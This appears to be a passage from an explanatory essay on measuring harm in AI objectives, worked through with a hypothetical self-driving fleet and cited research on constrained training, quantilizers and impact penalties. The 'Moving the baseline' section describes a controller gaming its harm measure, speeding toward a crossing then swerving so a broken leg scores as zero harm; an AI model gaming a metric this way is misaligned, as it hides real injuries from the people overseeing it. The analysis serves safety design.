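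The company could avoid this by comparing risks instead of victims. If policy B lowers every road user's risk, it makes nobody worse off in advance, whoever the victims turn out to be. Policy A may raise the risk to cyclists. Crash records for each group can provide evidence of this, even though they can't show what would have happened to any particular person.

*Quantifying Harm* proposes that the designer list groups in advance and add a penalty to the score if the average harm to any group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. This could discourage a controller from concentrating injuries among cyclists, but it would not protect a group that the designer forgot to list.

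### Moving the baseline

The default action does no harm by definition, so a company could make any policy look harmless by choosing it as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what would probably have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

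A system may also be able to change the baseline itself. Suppose the fleet's harm measure compares each manoeuvre with staying on course at the same speed. The controller could approach a busy crossing too fast, then swerve at the last moment and break a pedestrian's leg instead of killing them. The measure would record zero harm despite the broken leg, because the approach is the default and the swerve counts as a benefit.

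Leaving out an option can have the same effect. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond to a warning. The car steers into a safety fence without warning him, and he is injured. If its only other option was to do nothing, the fence was the better choice. But Bob says he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had warned him. The manufacturer's case therefore depends on its design having left out the option of a warning.

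A baseline that follows current practice can drift. Suppose the company's annual disabling injuries rise by 10 each year for five years, from 40 to 90, and then stay at 90. If the company compares each year with the one before, at a weight of 0.1, it records a harm of 1 in each of those five years and none afterwards. Compared with the original policy, the harm reaches 5 in the fifth year and stays there. A default utility can drift too. *Quantifying Harm* suggests that a patient who is used to living with a partly treated illness might reasonably have that state as their default. If pedestrians' defaults also fell as they got used to dangerous streets, the fleet's measured harm would fall.

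These tricks follow from the definitions and are not reports of what any real system has done. The company could guard against them by fixing the baseline before the controller starts, keeping it out of the controller's reach, and judging whole trips instead of single manoeuvres. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. If better roads and brakes would have cut deaths under the current policy from 10 to 6, a new policy with 8 deaths would still look like an improvement on the original 10. The baseline therefore needs updating, and someone other than the company should do it because the company's score depends on it.

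## Limits, uncertain weights and harms nobody listed

Even if a company never settles whether a disabling injury should count as a twentieth of a death or a fifth, it can require that its fleet disable no more people than it does now. Such a *cap* replaces the weight with a limit, and the controller then minimises deaths among the policies that stay within that limit.

### A cap for each level of severity

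Capping disabling injuries at the current 40 rules out policy A, which has 90. Of the remaining policies, C has the fewest deaths, so the controller picks C, which adds 500 minor injuries that no cap covers. If the company also caps deaths at 10 and minor injuries at 400, C fails too, and the controller picks B.

Separate caps on deaths and injuries can rule out a change that saves lives. Suppose better emergency care saves 5 of the 10 people who die each year but leaves them with disabling injuries. Disabling injuries rise from 40 to 45 and exceed the cap, even though no additional people are hurt. The company can avoid this by capping cumulative counts instead, at 10 deaths, 50 deaths and disabling injuries combined, and 450 casualties in total. The better care then passes, with counts of 5, 50 and 450, while A and C still fail.

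The controller can also let injuries rise as far as the caps allow for a very small reduction in deaths. For example, a variant of B might have 7.9 deaths, 40 disabling injuries and 400 minor ones. The controller would choose it over B because it meets every cap and has 0.1 fewer deaths, even though it has 4 more disabling injuries. Using a weighted score to compare options that meet the caps would discourage this. The company would need weights again, but the caps would limit the damage a bad weight could do.

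Caps are harder to meet than they look, because the fleet's figures are averages and actual casualties vary from year to year. If injuries happen independently of each other, a fleet that averages 40 disabling injuries a year will exceed a cap of 40 in nearly half of all years. Even policy B, which averages 36, will exceed it in more than one year in five. To stay within the cap in 19 years out of 20, the fleet would have to average about 31, and none of the four policies gets that low. The company might have to take vehicles off the road to comply.

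### How training turns a cap into a weight

Engineers often train software to obey a limit by using a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a weight that adjusts itself. If $D$ is the number of deaths and $J$ the number of disabling injuries, the controller minimises

$$D + \lambda\,(J - 40)$$

and the training process raises $\lambda$ whenever $J$ is above 40 and lowers it whenever $J$ is below 40, though never past zero.

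Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, rises by 0.001 for each disabling injury above the cap, and falls by 0.001 for each one below it. The controller first picks A, which is 50 injuries over the cap, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.05. A still has the best score, so $\lambda$ rises again to 0.10. Now C has the best score. It has exactly 40 disabling injuries, which is the cap, so $\lambda$ stops changing.

The final value of 0.10 depends on the cap and the available policies, so it doesn't measure how bad a disabling injury is. If C weren't an option, A and B would tie when $\lambda$ is about 0.074, and the controller would keep switching between them. It would run A for about 27 days a year and B for the rest, which would average out at the annual cap of 40. But during the 27 days on A, the fleet would disable people at more than twice the permitted rate.

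In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score a language model's possible replies by helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. They call the multiplier $\lambda$ a "shadow price" for harmfulness. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the average harm, so a simple search can find the value that just meets the limit. But the limit applies only to the average, and a single model scores every kind of harm.

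### What one pooled limit hides

That method borrows its structure from Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a very safe reply can offset a dangerous one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its tests with the average limit, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe late in training. The paper instead replaces each harm score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so a safe reply counts as zero and cannot offset a dangerous one. With this change, only a few replies in each batch stayed unsafe.

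Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for the same problem in simulated robots that have to reach a target while avoiding hazards. Each attempt had a limit of 25 on total violations. Across three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of attempts averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. Most of the trained robots also exceeded the limit on average, so their results are evidence that the training methods failed, not that the average was misleading. The exception was the CPO method, which averaged 19 in one task while its worst tenth of attempts averaged 139. However, CPO barely did that task, scoring 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods.

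Stricter limits didn't fix this in navigation tasks with many hazards. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened them, the robots stopped making progress before their worst attempts came within budget. But in two tasks where a robot had to run without breaking a speed limit, several methods brought the worst attempts within budget and kept performance high. This is probably because a robot can run well without speeding, whereas safe attempts at navigation were rare or achieved little. So a strict limit may barely reduce performance or nearly eliminate it, depending on what else the controller can do.

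A pooled limit can also move errors from one category to another. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, trained small language models to decide when to use a tool, ask a follow-up question or say they couldn't help. A limit on the average error improved the models' handling of requests they couldn't answer but made them worse at asking follow-up questions. Giving each training example its own limit, with its own multiplier, improved the models more evenly.

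Tightening the average limit didn't have the same effect. In a test on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues found that the largest violations persisted however strict the average limit became. Violations in the worst 5% of cases averaged 120 with an average limit and 2.4 with individual ones. Individual limits didn't necessarily reduce performance more. In a safety test, a model with individual limits refused every unsafe request and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness, while a model with an average limit lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate.

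*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest to testing separate caps. The researchers gave a simulated car one budget for entering hazard zones and another for hitting pillars. When they loosened only the hazard budget, the hazard cost rose to 7.86 and the pillar cost stayed at 1.03. When they loosened only the pillar budget, the pillar cost was 5.23 and the hazard cost was 1.40. The car's violations were concentrated in the category with the looser budget, much as C's extra injuries fall in the one category without a cap.

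Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm takes more work. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) has to learn a separate predictor for every kind of cost. Separate limits can also make a system do less, since that method permits only behaviour that meets all of them at once. In *MultiRisk* (2025), a language model withholds its answer if any one of three risk scores is too high, so adding a threshold may increase the number of unanswered questions but never reduce it.

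Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tried something closer to the dominance test. Their training compares the full distribution of a model's harm scores with that of the model it started from, and rewards improvement at every point. In five of seven versions, 94% to 97% of replies were safe, compared with 93% under a limit on average harm. Three of the seven were less helpful. The safety gains are small and were judged by a model also used in training, so they are only modest evidence for the approach.

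The fleet's caps should be checked for smaller groups as well as for the total, because a company could stay at 40 disabling injuries a year while the number suffered by cyclists doubled.

### Scoring each policy by its worst weight

A company can use weights without knowing their exact values. Suppose everyone agrees that a disabling injury has a weight between 0.04 and 0.2, and that a minor one has a weight of 0.005. The company could score each policy's harm using the weight in that range that makes the policy look worst, then choose the policy with the lowest score.

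| Policy | Score at 0.04 | Score at 0.2 (worst) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 13.6 | 20 | 4 |
| A | 9.6 | 24 | 6.85 |
| B | 11.39 | 17.15 | 1.79 |
| C | 13.1 | 19.5 | 3.5 |

The controller picks B. It would reject A even though A has the best score at the low end of the range.

Every policy's worst score comes from the highest weight, because a higher weight can only add to the harm. So this rule is the same as using a weight of 0.2, and the bottom of the range makes no difference. The last column shows a rule that uses both ends. *Regret* is how much worse a policy scores than the best available policy at the same weight. B also has the smallest maximum regret, at 1.79.

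The company shouldn't set the range, because it could get policy A approved by arguing for an upper limit below about 0.073. A regulator could set it, with advice from trauma doctors, people who live with these injuries, and the cyclists and pedestrians at risk. The regulator should do this before seeing how the policies score, and should also set a range for minor injuries. If the weight for a minor injury could be as high as 0.01, policy C's worst score is 24 and the current policy's is 22, so C would no longer count as an improvement.

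If a cautious regulator makes the range of weights for a disabling injury very wide, the measure can favor a policy with more deaths. Take a policy E with 4 deaths, 50 disabling injuries and 400 minor ones. Compared with the current policy, it has 6 fewer deaths and 10 more disabling injuries, which most people would probably accept. With the top of the range at 0.2, E has a worst score of 16 and beats B. With the top at 1, E's worst score is 56 and the current policy's is 52, so the company would prefer the current policy, even though 6 more people die under it.

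Regret is less affected by a wide range. If the top of the range is 0.4, the worst-score rule prefers B to E, by 24.35 to 26. But E is at most 1.65 behind the best policy, while B could be 3.39 behind, so a company that minimises regret would choose E. However, regret depends on the list of options, so someone could change the result by adding a policy that nobody intends to adopt.

### Harms that aren't on the list

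None of this accounts for harms the table omits. A passenger might be physically unhurt in a crash but too frightened to travel for years. Brake dust from the fleet might make people along its routes ill a decade later.

One precaution is a *residual category*, which gives any harm that doesn't fit the list a high default weight until independent reviewers decide where it belongs. A default weight of 0.2 gives the company a reason to find out what these harms are, whereas with a weight of 0 it would gain by putting as many harms as possible in the category and not investigating them.

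The drawback is that trivial complaints can block a good policy. With disabling injuries weighted at 0.2 and minor ones at 0.005, B scores 17.15 and the current policy 20. Fifteen unclassified complaints under B would add 3 points and make it look slightly worse than the current policy, even if all of them turned out to be mild headaches. Reviewers would therefore have to classify complaints quickly. They would also have to look just as hard for unlisted harms under the current policy, or any new policy would look dangerous merely because people were watching it more closely.

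A residual category also does nothing until somebody notices the harm. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to make a system cautious earlier. It treats the weights that designers write down as evidence about what they want, and not as the final word. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true weights} \mid \text{chosen weights}) \propto P(\text{chosen weights} \mid \text{true weights}) \times P(\text{true weights})$$

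The middle term assumes that designers tend to choose weights that work well in the setting they have in mind.

Suppose the fleet's engineers chose their weights while looking at crash records from streets where brake dust hardly varied. Those weights would have worked equally well there whether the true weight of lung disease was 0 or 0.5, so leaving it out is no evidence that the engineers don't care about it. The system treats both values as possible. If it also plans for the worse one, 0.5, it will avoid a policy that produces far more dust than usual, as C's hard braking might.

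This caution works only if the system tracks dust and knows which setting the engineers had in mind. A system that plans for the worst might also avoid beneficial changes, such as unusually quiet streets, because they would be just as unfamiliar as unusually dusty ones.

### Staying close to current practice

If nobody can list every harm, another approach is to discourage large changes of any kind. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* describes some of the early work. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty based on how different the world would probably be if the system had never existed. A year later, Krakovna and colleagues compared several such penalties in small simulated worlds.

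It is hard to decide what counts as a large change. Policy B alters every trip because it cuts speeds a little everywhere, while Policy A might reroute only a third of trips. A penalty on the number of altered trips would therefore penalize Policy B most, even though it is the safest. A penalty on any change in casualties would discourage the company from saving lives. A penalty only on increases in harm would again require a list of harms.

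Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an idealised version, in which the system must keep everything outside its measure unchanged. Any improvement in the measure is then a real improvement, as long as the measure values the listed harms correctly. Taken literally, this rule would stop a deaths-only controller from adopting B, because B also reduces injuries. If the rule forbids only increases in unlisted harms, it becomes a set of caps on them. But a company can't cap a harm it doesn't know about, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* acknowledges that the approach will be hard to implement reliably.

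*Quantilizers*, which Taylor introduced in 2016, limit how hard a system optimises by picking at random from the top fraction $q$ of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose human planners have proposed 1,000 policies, and the one with the best score would cause a disaster through some unlisted harm. An ordinary optimiser would choose that policy, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 100 has a 1% chance of choosing it.

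No policy is more than $1/q$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole list. The expected unlisted harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times (here, 10 times) what it would be if the company chose at random. A smaller $q$ gives better scores on average but weaker protection.

The protection depends on having a long list of mostly reasonable proposals. With only the four policies in the table, the half with the fewest deaths is A and C, so the controller would choose A half the time. Frequent draws are also dangerous, because a system that drew a new policy every day, with a 1% chance of picking a disastrous one each time, would have about a 97% chance of picking one within a year. The company also gives up some benefit, because it gets a typical policy from the top 100 instead of the best.

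*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends quantilizers partly because they might be easier to correct after someone finds a mistake in the objective. Its theorems are about systems that optimise without limit, so they give a reason to look for an alternative but don't show that quantilizers work.

### Updating the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the measure. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either give the system a new objective or switch it off. They should choose the objective by *sensitivity*, which is the value of a small improvement divided by the amount of limited resources it uses.

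Suppose a month of engineering work could prevent either half a death or 4 disabling injuries. If each injury is weighted at 0.2 of a death, the 4 injuries count as 0.8 of a death, so the measure should favor preventing injuries. Once the easy fixes are done, the same work might prevent only 2 injuries, which count as 0.4 of a death, and the measure should then favor preventing deaths.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement, but only under certain conditions:

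- The system makes an unlisted harm worse only when doing so helps with a listed one. Without this assumption, the best worst-case choice is to switch the system off immediately, because it might do enormous unlisted harm for a tiny gain before the first review.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- The measure covers the most sensitive harms, and some harms are still more sensitive than others. Once the leading ones are equal, the guarantee ends.
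- The system doesn't interfere with people who want to change its objective.

They also combine their two remedies. If the measure always covers the most and the least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the model eventually reaches the best possible outcome.

Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure. Different harms become important at different times, so people would need to be able to measure all of them. They would also need to know the true value of each harm to work out its sensitivity. A company that could do that wouldn't need a simplified measure. Using several measures at once helps, but they could all miss the same harm.

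Neth also considers the less demanding strategy of using the best measure available and stopping when things get worse. People then need to know only whether the overall situation is improving, but even that can be difficult. If brake dust takes ten years to make people ill, the warning comes ten years late. If crashes increase during an icy winter, the company might abandon a policy that was preventing a larger increase. And stopping only limits the damage, without guaranteeing any benefit.

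Incident reviews and outcome audits can find some of the harms that a measure leaves out. In an incident review, someone reads the full account of a crash or complaint and looks for harms that the form had no place for. In an outcome audit, researchers contact a random sample of people a year later, including some recorded as unhurt, and ask open questions about their lives since. If the researchers also interview similar people who weren't in a crash, an audit can find harms that nobody has connected with the vehicle, which a review would miss.

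A small sample is enough to find common harms. If 5% of people with minor injuries become afraid to travel, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a harm that affects one casualty in a thousand, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000, which is more than six years of casualties for this fleet, so companies would need to pool their records. Interviews with casualties would never reveal illness among people who live beside the road, so researchers would have to compare disease rates between neighbourhoods over many years.

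Naming the harm can make a difference, as it did with the "Okay" habit in the counselling experiment. When reviewers add a category to the fleet's measure, they should rescore earlier years from the original files, including the years that set the caps. Otherwise the new category will look like a sudden rise in harm, and the company will have a good reason to oppose the next one.
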